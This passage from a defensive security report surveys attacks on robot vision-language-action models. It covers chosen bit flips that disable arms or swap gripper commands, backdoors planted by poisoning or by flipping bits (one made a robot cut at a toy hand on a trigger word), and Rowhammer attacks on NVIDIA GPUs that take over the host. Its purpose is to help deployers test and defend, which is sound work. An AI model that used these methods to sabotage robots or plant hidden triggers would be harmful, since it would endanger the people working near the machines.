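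Many other differences between the models could explain the gap. π₀ has about half as many weights as OpenVLA, a separate action expert and different training, and it predicts actions in chunks, several at a time. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning* found in its experiments that a diffusion policy, a close relative of flow matching, built up less error than plain regression, and that predicting several actions at once helped further. Chunking can't fully explain the gap, because OpenVLA-OFT also uses it and failed after one flip. Gao and colleagues describe the gap as an observation about the models they tested, not an identified effect of the action head. The order of the two flow models is also puzzling. By their first-order estimate, one flip does more open-loop damage to π₀.₅ than to π₀, yet π₀.₅ took more flips to stop.

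The number of flips needed may also fall as attackers improve. In *FlipVLA*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) needed 68 chosen flips to make another flow-matching model, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, fail when a particular object was in view. Its weights were in BF16, so the count isn't directly comparable, but it is a good reason not to treat 100 flips as a safety margin for flow-matching models.

### Three flips that reverse the gripper

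Gao and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could cause one particular wrong action, which might draw less attention than a robot that fails at everything. They chose three bit flips in discrete OpenVLA to do this. The altered model swapped the gripper's open and close commands on 99% of steps, while the arm's movement changed by only about 0.003.

Limits on speed or position would not catch this failure, because the arm would follow almost the same path as before, stay inside every limit, and let go of whatever it was holding. The harm would depend on the load, and could range from a nuisance if the arm dropped a sponge to an injury if it dropped a pan of hot oil.

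After 30 bit flips, 60% of the model's commands fell outside the range of the unaltered model's commands, and 41% reversed direction.

All of these figures are open-loop, meaning that the altered model received recorded images from a robot that had behaved correctly, and no robot carried out the model's output. In a real attempt, a gripper that opened at the start would never pick up the object, so the later images would look quite different. The test shows that a few bit flips can change one part of the action almost in isolation, but it doesn't show what a robot with those flips would do.

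### The trial on a real arm

Gao and colleagues report one trial on a physical robot, a six-joint arm that had to place a block in a bowl. The arm ran a version of π₀.₅ trained on real recordings. A collaborator used software to set 100 weights to the values that 100 chosen INT8 bit flips would have produced.

| Weights | Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 14 of 20 | 45.7–88.1% |
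| 100 chosen flips | 0 of 20 | 0–16.8% |
| 100 random flips | 16 of 20 | 56.3–94.3% |

Chance does not plausibly explain the difference between 0 and 14. If the flips had no effect, the probability of a gap at least this large would be about 3 in a million (Fisher's exact test). The random flips did no detectable harm, and the difference between 16 and 14 could easily be due to chance.

The trial therefore shows that chosen flips can cause failures outside simulators too. Of the 100 chosen flips, 99 were in a single layer close to the model's output, and all 100 hit one of the two bits that change an INT8 weight most. The random flips, however, were spread over the whole model and all eight bit positions. A fairer control would have put random flips in the same layer and the same bit positions. Without one, we can't tell how much of the damage came from choosing individual weights and how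 much came from making large changes to that layer.

The trial also covered only one task and one arm, and the flips were chosen for that task. Because the flips were made in software, the trial did not show whether anyone could cause them in the arm's memory. In *FATCAT*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) have since reported that a real arm moved erratically after they physically caused faults in its computer, including in loaded weights, so the evidence from real robots no longer comes only from changes made in software.

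Gao and colleagues measured success by whether the block ended up in the bowl, so an arm that stops short of the bowl and an arm that hits someone in the face both score zero. Their real-robot results don't include speeds, forces or collisions. The score of 0 out of 20 therefore shows that the robot could no longer do the task, but it is very little evidence of whether the robot became dangerous.

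### Why random flips spare INT8 models and ruin BF16 ones

Whether random bit flips are harmless depends heavily on the number format. In open loop, 300 random flips in the INT8 version of OpenVLA-OFT moved its action by no more than about 0.004. Gao and colleagues found that converting the model to INT8 had already moved the action by 0.003, so the flips had about as much effect as ordinary rounding.

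The INT8 format helps explain why random flips do less damage than chosen ones. A flip in a random bit position changes a weight by an average of 32 times the row's scale, or about a quarter of the largest weight in the row. The changed weight is usually one of thousands in the same sum, and random errors in different places partly cancel out. Chosen flips do damage because they hit weights with an unusually strong effect on the robot's action and push the action in a consistent direction.

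In BF16, the same model broke easily. Flipping the top exponent bit of one large weight changed the action by 0.306, or 38% of its usual size, and ten or more random flips produced "not a number" values.

Zhao and colleagues ran a much larger closed-loop test of OpenVLA-OFT in BF16 on LIBERO-Spatial, over 2,000 attempts for each version of the model. As a control, they flipped 68 random bits. Success fell from about 98% to 0% in ordinary scenes, in scenes with irrelevant objects added, and in scenes with the object they used as a trigger.

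Simple arithmetic makes this unsurprising. One BF16 bit in 16 is the top exponent bit. In any weight smaller than 2, which covers nearly all of them in a typical model, that bit is 0, and flipping it makes the weight absurdly large. The chance that 68 random flips include at least one such bit is

1 − (15/16)^68 ≈ 0.99

The two papers therefore don't contradict each other, although one finds 300 random flips harmless and the other finds 68 fatal. An owner needs to know the weights' format in memory before applying either result.

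Random flips are not always harmless, even in INT8 models. Models described as INT8 usually keep a few small groups of numbers in a more precise format, such as the constants that a layer adds to its output. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of single random flips in six image and audio models. By the paper's measure of the change in output, a flip in a typical high-precision group did 65 to 12,000 times as much damage as a flip in a typical INT8 group. The high-precision numbers were also more sensitive in four language models.

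These groups are so small that a random flip in the model almost never hits them, which makes INT8 look safer than it is. Gao and colleagues left the scales out of their attack, but those would also be an easier target because, according to *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026), a flip in a scale can cause the same enormous errors as one in a floating-point weight.

Random flips can also occasionally cause severe damage. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes 500 random trials on OPT-125M, a small language model with INT8 weights. Most left the model nearly normal, but 26 (5.2%) wrecked its output, and a follow-up search found single bits that could do this on their own. The trials flipped 3 bits in every 10,000, a far higher rate than 300 flips in 56 billion, so they don't imply that 5% of random faults would disable a robot. They do show that an average over a few random trials can miss a rare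 but severe failure.

### Running a fault test before deployment

A deployer can test how its own model behaves with damaged weights, and the random version of the test requires no knowledge of how to attack a model. The test should use the exact file that the robot will run, in the same number format, and should run on a computer that isn't connected to a robot.

The tester first runs the unaltered model in a simulator from a fixed list of starting positions. A script then flips a set number of random bits in the loaded copy, and the tester repeats the same runs. Before flipping a new set of bits, the script reloads the approved file and checks its hash so that earlier flips don't carry over.

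The runs have to be repeatable, or the tester can't tell the effect of a flip from the model's own randomness. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) present LLMFI, a tool for running repeatable fault tests on language models. A settings file fixes the type, place and time of each fault, and the tool switches off random choices in the model's output, so the same input always gives the same answer. LLMFI adds about 10 to 15% to the running time. For a flow-matching robot model, the tester would also have to fix the starting noise.

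The number of random draws matters as much as the number of attempts. Suppose one draw in twenty breaks the model, roughly the rate in *Rotated Robustness*. A set of five draws would then contain no such failure 77% of the time, and it takes 59 draws to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A deployer would therefore learn more about rare draws that break the model from 100 draws with ten attempts each than from five draws with 200 attempts each, though both take 1,000 attempts in total.

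Xie, Wan and colleagues (2026) give a useful example of scoring in *CREATE*. They introduced random errors into the INT8 calculations, not the stored weights, of systems that plan and carry out tasks, mainly in the video game Minecraft. They repeated every trial at least 100 times and recorded the average number of steps as well as the success rate, since a damaged system may still finish but take much longer. They also tested the parts separately and found that the planning part failed at lower error rates than the part that carried out the task.

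A robot's deployer should add measurements related to injury risk, such as top speed, contact force, wrong gripper commands and movements outside the permitted area. Running the test with and without the robot's safety limits shows which failures the limits catch. The tester should also record what the software does when the model returns "not a number", because it might stop the arm, repeat the last command or pass the value to the motors.

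The scales, the normalization files and any high-precision numbers need to be tested with their own random bit flips, because they take up so little space that random flips across the whole model would almost never hit them.

Testing with chosen bit flips requires specialists, but it gives a better idea of what a capable attacker could do. It also produces a list of the bits that would disable the robot, which the deployer has to keep secret. The list shows where the damaging bits cluster, which can help the deployer decide which weights to protect first.

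If the model keeps working after thousands of random flips, the deployer has decent evidence that it can tolerate occasional random faults of the kind tested. The test can also show that a new version of the model is more fragile than the old one, or that the software handles impossible values badly. The results apply only to the version tested, so the deployer needs to repeat the test after fine-tuning the model or converting it to another format.

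If a test with chosen flips needs 200 of them to stop the robot, a later search may find a smaller set that also works. Neither test measures how likely anyone is to cause flips on the robot's own computer. The count is also irrelevant to someone who can replace the weights file, since that person can change all 7 billion weights as easily as three.

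## Why ordinary tests miss some altered models

Before accepting a robot model, a buyer usually has the robot attempt its tasks many times and counts the successes. This acceptance test would catch most of the damage described so far, because a robot that never gets the block into the bowl fails it. A backdoor is much harder to catch, because the robot fails only when the trigger appears and the buyer doesn't know what the trigger is.

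### A backdoor made from 68 bit flips

FlipVLA, the attack by Zhao and colleagues, adds a backdoor to a finished model without further training. The attacker knows the model's weights and can study its internal calculations on a copy. They collect images of the robot's workspace with and without a chosen object, use them to decide which bits to flip, and later put the object where the robot's cameras can see it. They can't change the training data, the instructions or the control software. The attacker wants the robot to fail whenever the object is in view, but doesn't choose how it fails.

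The method relies on visual features that the model already has. Because the network has learned to tell objects apart, it reacts slightly differently when the picture contains, for example, a red mug. Sixty of the flips make one such reaction strong for the red mug and close to zero for the background and other objects. The other eight make that reaction disturb the information the model uses to compute the robot's movements. When there is no mug, the changed weights have almost no effect.

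Zhao and colleagues tested two models on the four LIBERO suites, OpenVLA-OFT with its direct-regression head and GR00T N1.7 with its flow-matching head.

| Model and suite | Success without the trigger, before → after | Success with the trigger in view, before → after | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, Spatial | 97.6% → 98.0% | 97.2% → 9.9% | 90.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Goal | 96.2% → 96.0% | 90.0% → 1.0% | 98.7% |
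| OpenVLA-OFT, Object | 99.5% → 98.5% | 96.6% → 0% | 99.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Long | 95.0% → 94.5% | 75.5% → 2.0% | 96.8% |
| GR00T N1.7, Spatial | 96.5% → 97.0% | 95.0% → 7.5% | 92.6% |
| GR00T N1.7, Goal | 98.0% → 96.5% | 88.5% → 5.0% | 92.9% |
| GR00T N1.7, Object | 98.5% → 99.0% | 97.0% → 0% | 100% |
| GR00T N1.7, Long | 90.0% → 91.0% | 77.5% → 5.5% | 93.9% |

The last column is easy to misread. It is the share of successes that the trigger destroys, multiplied by the share of normal performance that survives. For OpenVLA-OFT on Spatial, that gives

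(97.18 − 9.86) / 97.18 × 98.00 / 97.60 = 0.902

An attack success rate of 90% therefore means that the robot failed to complete its task in nine attempts out of ten, not that it performed an action the attacker chose.

Without the trigger, the largest drop in success rate was 1.5 percentage points, for GR00T N1.7 on Goal. The success rate rose in four of the eight rows, so most of these changes may well be due to chance, and there might be no drop for an acceptance test to detect.

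The trigger is also quite specific. In the most detailed tests, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in fewer than 2% of attempts with a red mug in view, in various poses, but in at least 92% with a green, blue, yellow or cyan one. With an orange mug, it succeeded in 65% to 83% of attempts. Zhao and colleagues suggest that orange is close enough to red to set off the backdoor some of the time. A tester who happened to use an orange mug might therefore notice that something was wrong.

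All of these trials took place in simulation, and Zhao and colleagues changed the bits in software. They did not show that anyone could flip 68 chosen bits in a robot's memory. But someone who can write to the weights file could make the same changes without causing memory faults.

### A failed attempt at the same thing

Gao and colleagues also tried, without success, to hide a trigger, in this case a checkerboard pattern in the camera image. Their search penalised any change to the model's normal behaviour. On images without the pattern, this kept the model's action tokens within three steps of the correct ones, on a scale of 256. But in closed loop, after 10 to 30 flips, the robot failed every task when the pattern was absent.

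The result shows that testing on recorded images can mislead, because this useless model would have looked nearly perfect on them. It doesn't rule out hidden triggers, since Gao and colleagues allowed only one flip per weight in an INT8 model. Zhao and colleagues worked in BF16 and could flip several bits of the same weight, which allows much larger changes. The search method also mattered. When Zhao and colleagues used a search that didn't separate recognising the mug from disturbing the movement, attack success stayed below 1% with the same number of flips, 68.

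The 68 flips can't be compared directly with the 100 to 300 that Gao and colleagues needed for flow-matching models, so the lower count doesn't show that the attack now takes less effort. The number formats differ, and the attacks target different parts of the model. Gao and colleagues' flips were mostly inside the part that refines the action, while those in GR00T were in the module that feeds it, so the flow-matching head received wrong information about the scene. The goals differ too, since Gao and colleagues' attack stops the robot altogether, while Zhao and colleagues' has to leave it working when the trigger is absent. Zhao and colleagues also set the budget of 68 in advance, so it isn't a minimum, and 38 flips were enough to push OpenVLA-OFT's success below 10% with the trigger in view.

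### Backdoors put in by training

Most published backdoors in robot models are inserted during training. The attacker either adds recordings that pair the trigger with a wrong movement or changes the training procedure, so the model learns to respond wrongly to the trigger as it learns the task. The warehouse's contractor could do either. The table gives the main results for four such attacks, all described below.

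| Attack | What the attacker controls | Trigger | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuTRAP | Training data or tuning for a small add-on to a language model | A word such as "herical" | 99.4–100% accuracy on clean requests | Harmful plan in 97.3–100% of cases |
| BadVLA | The training process, including its data and objective | A block of pixels, a red mug or a red stick | 93.3–100% task success | 0–5% task success |
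| DropVLA | A small share of the training recordings | A visual patch, sometimes with particular words | No visible loss of performance | Gripper release in 98–99% of cases |
| INFUSE | The base model, before the owner fine-tunes it | A blue mug | 92.2–98.0% task success | 0–5.4% task success |

*MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025), later presented at the robotics conference IROS 2026, describes an attack on a planner instead of a VLA model. The planner is a language model on a server that turns a request such as "make coffee" into a list of steps. To adapt it to a kitchen or a warehouse, a developer trains a "soft prompt", a short series of numbers that goes in front of every request. The attacker corrupts only the soft prompt and leaves the language model unchanged.

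The soft prompt had 64 entries. For the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2, each entry is 4,096 numbers long, so the whole prompt is about 260,000 numbers. A hash of the language model would still match, because the backdoor is in a separate file less than a ten-thousandth of the model's size.

In a demonstration on a real robot arm, the team added the word "herical" to a request to serve an apple. The robot put the apple on a cutting board, picked up a toy knife and cut at a toy hand. Press accounts, including Gadget's *Secret trigger words can make robots dangerous*, give the trigger as "CF". Adnan Siraj Rakin, one of the developers, told Gadget that the attack is practical because many robotics companies don't train their own language models and may use one that a third party trained.

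Al Nahian and colleagues also tested how well the attacked planners handled ordinary requests in a household simulator. In all five models they compared, the attacked planners had a slightly higher average success rate than the unattacked ones, but success rates on individual tasks changed a lot in both directions. One model's success at "relax on sofa" rose from 32% to 88%, while another's at "pet cat" fell from 74% to 37%. Differences like these probably come from retraining in general, so a tester who saw only the drop on "pet cat" might have become suspicious for a reason that had little to do with the backdoor.

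Nonsense words would be a better test for this type of backdoor. When Al Nahian and colleagues chose ten triggers by hand, other words set off the harmful plan up to 71.6% of the time. With triggers chosen by their own method, the figure was 2.5%. If each wrong word had an independent 2.5% chance of setting it off, trying 100 of them would expose the backdoor with a probability of

1 − 0.975^100 ≈ 0.92

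A harmful plan is also easy to recognise because its steps are in words, so the same team's PROTEA can check each step before the robot carries it out. A VLA model outputs a series of movements, which is much harder to judge by reading.

In *BadVLA*, Zhou, Tie and colleagues (2025) attacked OpenVLA, a VLA model. They first trained its image-processing part to react differently when a trigger was present, then trained the rest on honest recordings only. The movements in the data are therefore all correct, and someone checking the recordings for bad demonstrations would find none. *BadVLA* also reports that two simpler ways of poisoning the model reduced its success rate to zero even without the trigger, which any acceptance test would have caught. Acceptance tests are therefore useful against clumsy attackers, who may well give themselves away.

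The DropVLA attack targets one particular action. Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *DropVLA* that they could covertly steer safety-critical actions without visible loss of normal performance. *AttackVLA* (2025), a comparison of attacks on VLA models, describes the work under its earlier name, TabVLA, as making the robot release its gripper when a trigger appears. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, says the trigger can combine a patch in the image with particular words. Failure First's *DropVLA*, a secondary summary, reports that 0.31% of the training recordings were poisoned.

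That would be about three recordings in a thousand. If the warehouse checked 100 of its contractor's 1,000 recordings at random, it would have only a 27% chance of picking at least one of the three, and would still have to notice what was wrong with it. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) describes an attack that poisons 1% of the data and redirects the robot's whole path instead of a single action.

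### Fine-tuning doesn't reliably remove a backdoor

The evidence conflicts on whether owners can remove a backdoor from a downloaded model by fine-tuning it on their own clean recordings. *BadVLA* reports that its backdoor withstands fine-tuning, but Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, found that it mostly doesn't. After they fine-tuned a BadVLA model on clean data, its average attack success on OpenVLA was only 31.7%. Their own attack, INFUSE, kept 95.3% under the same conditions.

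Zhou, Wei and colleagues' explanation is that fine-tuning changes some parts of a model far more than others. The vision and language parts changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the action head and the part that reads the robot's joint positions. INFUSE trains the backdoor only into the parts that hardly change. When the researchers put it into the parts that change most, attack success after fine-tuning was 10.8%, and when they spread it over the whole model, it was 42.2%. This comparison supports their explanation well, even if one doubts a team's tests of a rival method.

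INFUSE also worked on a real Franka arm, with an average attack success rate of 79.8% over three tasks. This result is weaker evidence that an owner wouldn't notice the alteration, because even the unaltered model succeeded in only 29.3% of attempts. Attack success after fine-tuning averaged 85.9% for π₀.₅ in simulation.

The owner can't easily clean the model in other ways either. Zhou, Wei and colleagues reset up to a fifth of the model's modules, and attack success fell only to 90.4%. Heavily compressing the camera images lowered it to 87.5%. Fine-tuning may remove a carelessly made backdoor, but it isn't reliable enough to count as a security control.

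### How many trials a test would need

Suppose a buyer wants to detect the largest fall in ordinary performance that Zhao and colleagues found, from 98% to 96.5%. A standard formula gives the number of attempts needed with each version, for a 5% risk of a false alarm (the 1.96, for a two-sided test) and an 80% chance of noticing a real difference (the 0.84):

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.98 × 0.02 + 0.965 × 0.035) / (0.98 − 0.965)² ≈ 1,860

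That is about 1,900 attempts with each version. On a real robot arm, at two minutes per attempt, the comparison would take more than five days of continuous running. With 50 attempts per version, which is more usual, the success rate would have to fall by roughly 16 percentage points for the test to have the same chance of detecting the drop.

Even the long test is a poor use of five days, because it depends on the fall being real and requires an unaltered version for comparison. A buyer who has a trustworthy unaltered copy can compare the two files instead.

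Attempts without the trigger cannot reveal a backdoor, however many the tester runs. If the trigger appeared by chance in one scene in 1,000, the tester would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of encountering it. A model that normally succeeds 98% of the time would fail about 60 of those attempts for ordinary reasons, and the failure caused by the trigger would be mixed in with them. Testers should therefore keep the images from failed attempts and look for something the scenes have in common.

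Deliberately varying the scene is much more efficient. A model that normally succeeds 97% of the time fails three attempts in a row about once in 37,000 tries, so three attempts per object are enough to flag a trigger as strong as FlipVLA's. The tester could try 300 objects in 900 attempts, half the number needed for one version in the comparison above. This works only if one of the 300 is the right object, and attackers have several ways to make that unlikely:

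- *FlowHijack* (2026), an attack on flow-matching models, uses ordinary states of the scene as triggers, such as an inverted cup or an open drawer. A tester who only adds new objects would never produce them.
- *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) describes a backdoor that needs a particular starting pose, a two-part image pattern and a phrase in the instruction, all at once. Its training data includes partial combinations with normal movements, so that no single condition sets it off. With 100 candidates for each condition, testing them one at a time takes 300 tests, but there are a million combinations.
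- Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TrapVLA*, make the failure itself look ordinary. Their trigger can cause the robot to grasp slightly to one side of the object, which a tester would probably record as a normal miss.

*TrustVLA* (2026) looks for the backdoor while the robot runs. It assumes an owner who can't retrain the model and doesn't know the trigger, but can inspect the model's internal calculations and record a few clean attempts for reference. It is designed for triggers that occupy a compact part of the image, such as a patch or a mug. For triggers that change the whole image or are inseparable from the task's own objects, possibly including an open drawer that the robot has to close, it aims only to detect the problem and fail safely, so the robot may not be able to continue. It doesn't cover trigger words.

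### A changed model and a bad approved model

If someone makes FlipVLA's 68 changes in an approved weights file, a hash check catches them even when an acceptance test doesn't. But if the contractor's file already contained a backdoor when the warehouse approved it, the check passes on all twenty arms every day. A signature wouldn't help either, because it would only confirm that the file is the one the warehouse approved.

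Comparing a model with an earlier copy can still catch some bad models. Suppose someone puts an INFUSE-style backdoor into a base model and uploads it to a public hub as an exact copy of the publisher's file. Its hash won't match the hash of the publisher's original. The comparison is useless if the publisher put the backdoor in, or if an attacker had already altered the publisher's copy. A fine-tuned model also has no trusted original to compare it with, since fine-tuning is supposed to change the weights. The warehouse could fine-tune the publisher's model itself, which would remove the contractor from the training process, but it would still have to trust whoever supplied the recordings.

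The repair also depends on whether the weights were altered before or after approval. If a robot's weights have changed since approval, the owner can reload the approved file and look for whoever or whatever changed them. If the approved file is bad, reloading it restores the backdoor, so the owner has to withdraw the approval and replace the file on every robot and in every backup. Because INFUSE survives fine-tuning, every model fine-tuned from the same base is also suspect, and the owner can find those models only with a record of each model's base.

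## Judging whether memory faults can be caused on a robot's computer

The bit-flip experiments on OpenVLA, π₀ and GR00T changed the weights in software, which requires write access. An attacker without write access needs a physical way to flip bits. The best-known is Rowhammer, which needs only a program running on the computer, with no tools or physical contact. The risk to a robot depends mainly on the type of memory in its computer and on who besides the owner can run programs there.

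### How reading one row of memory changes another

Working memory (DRAM) stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell. The cells sit in rows, and the memory has to open a whole row to read any cell in it. Because the charge leaks quickly, the computer keeps restoring it, or "refreshing" it. In GDDR6, a type of memory common on graphics cards, the computer refreshes every row at least once every 32 milliseconds.

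Opening a row makes the cells in neighbouring rows leak slightly faster. This is harmless in normal use, but if a program opens the same row thousands of times between two refreshes, a neighbouring cell can lose enough charge to read as the wrong value. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) measured how many openings this took on four NVIDIA cards. The lowest count was between 12,300 and 15,800, depending on the card. At 12,300, the program has to open the row about once every 2.6 microseconds for the full 32 milliseconds between refreshes. The program touches only memory it is allowed to use, so the usual limits on where each program may write don't stop it.

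Memory makers responded with target row refresh, in which the chip detects rows that open unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. The chip can track only a limited number of rows, and researchers have bypassed this defence on several generations of memory.

ECC instead repairs flips after they happen. Lin and colleagues infer that their NVIDIA cards store one check byte for every 16 bytes of data. The hardware corrects a single wrong bit in such a block and reports two wrong bits as an uncorrectable error. Three wrong bits can look like a single error in a fourth bit, in which case the hardware flips that bit too and passes on the bad data without a warning.

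A 16-byte block holds sixteen INT8 weights or eight BF16 weights. If an attacker flips one bit in each of three weights stored in different blocks, ECC repairs all three. To avoid both correction and detection, the attacker needs three flips within one block, which is much harder to arrange and limits the damage to neighbouring weights. ECC therefore defends well against scattered flips, though it has failed in other ways described below.

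### From eight flips to tens of thousands

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), at the University of Toronto, were the first to cause Rowhammer flips in the memory of an NVIDIA graphics card. Their attack, GPUHammer, ran on an RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6. It produced only eight flips across four banks, which are groups of rows in a memory chip. But on a shared card, a single flip could cut the accuracy of another user's neural network from 80% to 0.1%.

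Three more attacks followed in April 2026. Hu, Brown and colleagues tested 25 cards in *GDDRHammer* and found nearly all of the A6000s vulnerable. They also showed that bit flips in the card's memory could let an ordinary program read and write all of the host computer's main memory. GeForge and GPUBreach, from two other teams, produced fewer flips but also gave the attacker control of the host.

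GPUThor, published in August 2026, caused far more bit flips on the same model of card. All the counts below come from cards with ECC switched off.

| Attack | Card | Average flips per bank | What the researchers did with the flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 2 | Ruined another user's neural network |
| GeForge | RTX A6000 | 2.2 | Took control of the host |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 5.6 | Took control of the host |
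| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | 129 | Read and wrote all of the host's memory |
| GPUThor | RTX A6000 | 14,311 | Took control of the host |
| GPUThor | RTX A5000 | 23,597 | Took control of the host |
| GPUThor | RTX A4500 | 4,689 | Took control of the host |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000 | 4,548 | Took control of the host |

The GDDRHammer figure is the one Hu and colleagues report. Lin and colleagues give 94.8 in their comparison, but the trend is the same with either figure.

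Between July 2025 and August 2026, the count of memory faults caused in four banks of the A6000's memory rose from 8 to 57,247 because the attacks improved, not because the memory weakened. A low or zero count may mean only that nobody has yet found the right attack for that memory.

### What happened with ECC switched on

Lin and colleagues tested ECC only on the A6000, because the company that rented them the other three cards didn't let them switch it on. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* says the attack gave control of the host on all four cards with ECC on, but their paper reports this only for the A6000.

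On that card, hammering four banks caused 94 errors that ECC detected but couldn't correct, or about one an hour. It also caused one silent error, in which three flips got past ECC and the program kept running on bad data. After an uncorrectable error, every program on the card stops and the card is unusable until someone resets it. A robot whose model runs on the card would receive no new actions until then.

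For the other three cards, the only evidence comes from tests without ECC. All three had pairs of flips within 16 bytes, which ECC would have detected but not corrected. Only the A5000 had groups of three, and it had two. From these counts, Lin and colleagues estimate that an A5000 with ECC on would have an uncorrectable error about every 20 minutes.

NVIDIA has changed its advice as new results have appeared. After GPUHammer, the company told owners to switch on ECC, and The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) quotes its statement that this "mitigates the Rowhammer problem". NVIDIA issued a second notice in August 2026. According to OSG (2026), a network that shares computers among research institutions, NVIDIA now recommends combining ECC with an IOMMU, hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device such as a graphics card can reach. Owners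 should also watch for memory errors and unexpected resets. OSG warns that neither ECC nor a driver update can fully solve the problem.

Lin and colleagues also tried GPUThor on cards with two other types of graphics memory, an RTX 4090 (GDDR6X) and an A30 (HBM2), and caused no bit flips. This is only mildly reassuring, because they tested only one card of each type. They say that cards without flips may be safe or may be vulnerable to a more sophisticated attack.

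Lin and colleagues caused bit flips on the A6000 but not on the A10, a server card that also has GDDR6 memory and a graphics chip from the same family. Since such similar cards can differ this much, a result from either is a poor guide to whether flips can be caused on a robot's computer.

### The memory in robot computers

Many robots use NVIDIA's Jetson computers. Jetson Orin modules have LPDDR5 memory and Jetson Thor has LPDDR5X, both low-power types like those in phones. None of the five attacks in the table targeted either type. No one has established whether Rowhammer can flip bits on an Orin or a Thor.

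The graphics processor in the NVIDIA Jetson AGX Orin belongs to the Ampere generation, as do the four cards in which GPUThor caused memory faults, but this is not evidence that the Orin is vulnerable. Rowhammer is a weakness of the memory chips and their defences, not of the processor that reads them, and the Orin has different memory from those cards.

Low-power memory as a class isn't immune either. *GPUHammer* (2025) notes that earlier researchers had caused flips in LPDDR memory, in one case from a graphics processor that shared it with an ARM processor, the same general layout as a Jetson's. Hu and colleagues also cite measurements in which LPDDR4 flipped after as few as 4,800 openings, compared with 10,000 for DDR4 and 139,000 for the older DDR3. These results are a reason to test the Orin, but they don't establish whether its newer memory is vulnerable.

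ECC varies between Jetson models. The industrial version of the AGX Orin comes with it, and owners of other modules can check the data sheet and then the setting on the machine. Sims reports in *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* that NVIDIA's July 2025 advice to switch on ECC named Jetson among the affected product lines. That makes the setting worth checking, but it doesn't mean that NVIDIA has seen bit flips on a Jetson.

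The workstation results apply directly to some robots. A laboratory may run its robot's model on a desktop computer beside the arm, and a company may run its own on a rented server. If either machine contains one of the four cards, its owner should assume that a hostile program can cause bit flips.

### What researchers have shown so far

To disable a robot by flipping bits in its weights, an attacker must be able to cause bit flips in the memory of the robot's computer, change weights that matter, and make the robot fail as a result. People often treat evidence for one of these as evidence for all three.

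Causing flips is well established on the four workstation cards and remains an open question on Jetson.

Hitting chosen weights is harder. On the A6000 with ECC off, GPUThor flipped about one bit in 75,000. If an attacker needs three particular bits and can't influence where they sit in memory, the chance that all three are in cells that flip is

(1/75,000)³ ≈ 1 in 400 trillion

Attackers can improve these odds because many different sets of bits may disable the same model, and a program can sometimes influence where the computer places data. GPUHammer caused one damaging bit flip in another user's model. Lin and colleagues cite DeepHammer, a 2020 attack on ordinary computer memory that flipped a whole chain of chosen bits in neural networks. Hitting chosen weights is therefore possible in principle, but none of the five graphics-card attacks flipped a chosen set of bits in a robot model.

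If the weights are in BF16, the attacker may not need to choose which bits to flip. In Zhao and colleagues' software test, 68 random flips reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success rate to zero. GPUThor's best rate on the A6000 was 1,501 flips an hour, so 68 would take about three minutes if the weights happened to be in the affected rows. INT8 weights would probably withstand random flips much better. In the *Rotated Robustness* trials, a small INT8 language model stayed nearly normal after most random sets of flips, even at about 20 times the density that GPUThor produced. This comparison is rough, because the model wasn't a robot model and Rowhammer flips tend to cluster.

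Gao and colleagues stopped a real arm only by changing its weights in software, so the closest evidence that memory faults can make a robot fail is the erratic arm in Horvath and colleagues' physical fault tests. The graphics-card experiments didn't include a robot. Comparing flip counts from robot papers and Rowhammer papers isn't enough to show that an attack works, because the robot experimenters could pick any bit in the model, whereas the bits a Rowhammer attacker can reach depend on the memory.

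### Why administrator rights matter more than precise flips

Most of the recent attacks target the page table, the computer's record of which physical memory each program may use, so they don't need to hit particular weights. Flipping a bit in the right part of an entry can give a program access to memory that isn't its own. If that memory holds another part of the page table, the program can rewrite its own permissions and then read or write any memory.

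This takeover requires one suitable flip, or one suitable group of flips if ECC is on, instead of a set of flips spread across billions of weights. With ECC off, Lin and colleagues needed about a minute on each of their four cards, including the search for a usable flip. The same takeover took almost 22 hours on the A6000 with GPUHammer's older method. With ECC on, Lin and colleagues needed about four days of preparation and then less than two minutes for the takeover.

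Someone with this access has no reason to flip bits in the weights one at a time, because they can read the whole model, work out what to change, and overwrite as much of it as they want. ECC doesn't help against this. The hardware computes new check bits whenever a program writes to memory, so the altered weights pass the ECC check.

Turning on the IOMMU can stop some of these attacks from taking over the host. GDDRHammer and GeForge needed it to be off, which Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) describes as the default in the computer's start-up settings. GPUBreach worked with it on. When GPUThor caused an uncorrectable error, the attacker's program survived for about 10 milliseconds, which was long enough to take over the host only if the IOMMU was off. After a silent error, the program kept running and could take over the host even with the IOMMU on.

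OSG reports NVIDIA's view that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the takeover. That seems fair for the common case, since Lin and colleagues found only one silent error and 94 that were not silent. But the IOMMU protects the host's main memory, and on a computer with a separate graphics card, the loaded weights are in the card's own memory. An attacker who controls that memory can alter the weights without reaching the host. An attacker who also controls the host can replace the weights file on disk and switch off the software that checks it.

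Rowhammer is also only one of several ways to get administrator rights, and often not the easiest. ONEKEY, a security company, got them through a flaw in the start-up code of Jetson computers and recovered the disk encryption key. That attack requires physical access, which is often easier to get with a robot than with a server. NVIDIA has released a fix, and an owner who hasn't installed it, or whose robot still accepts a factory password, should deal with that before worrying about memory faults.

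### Deciding whether Rowhammer matters for a particular robot

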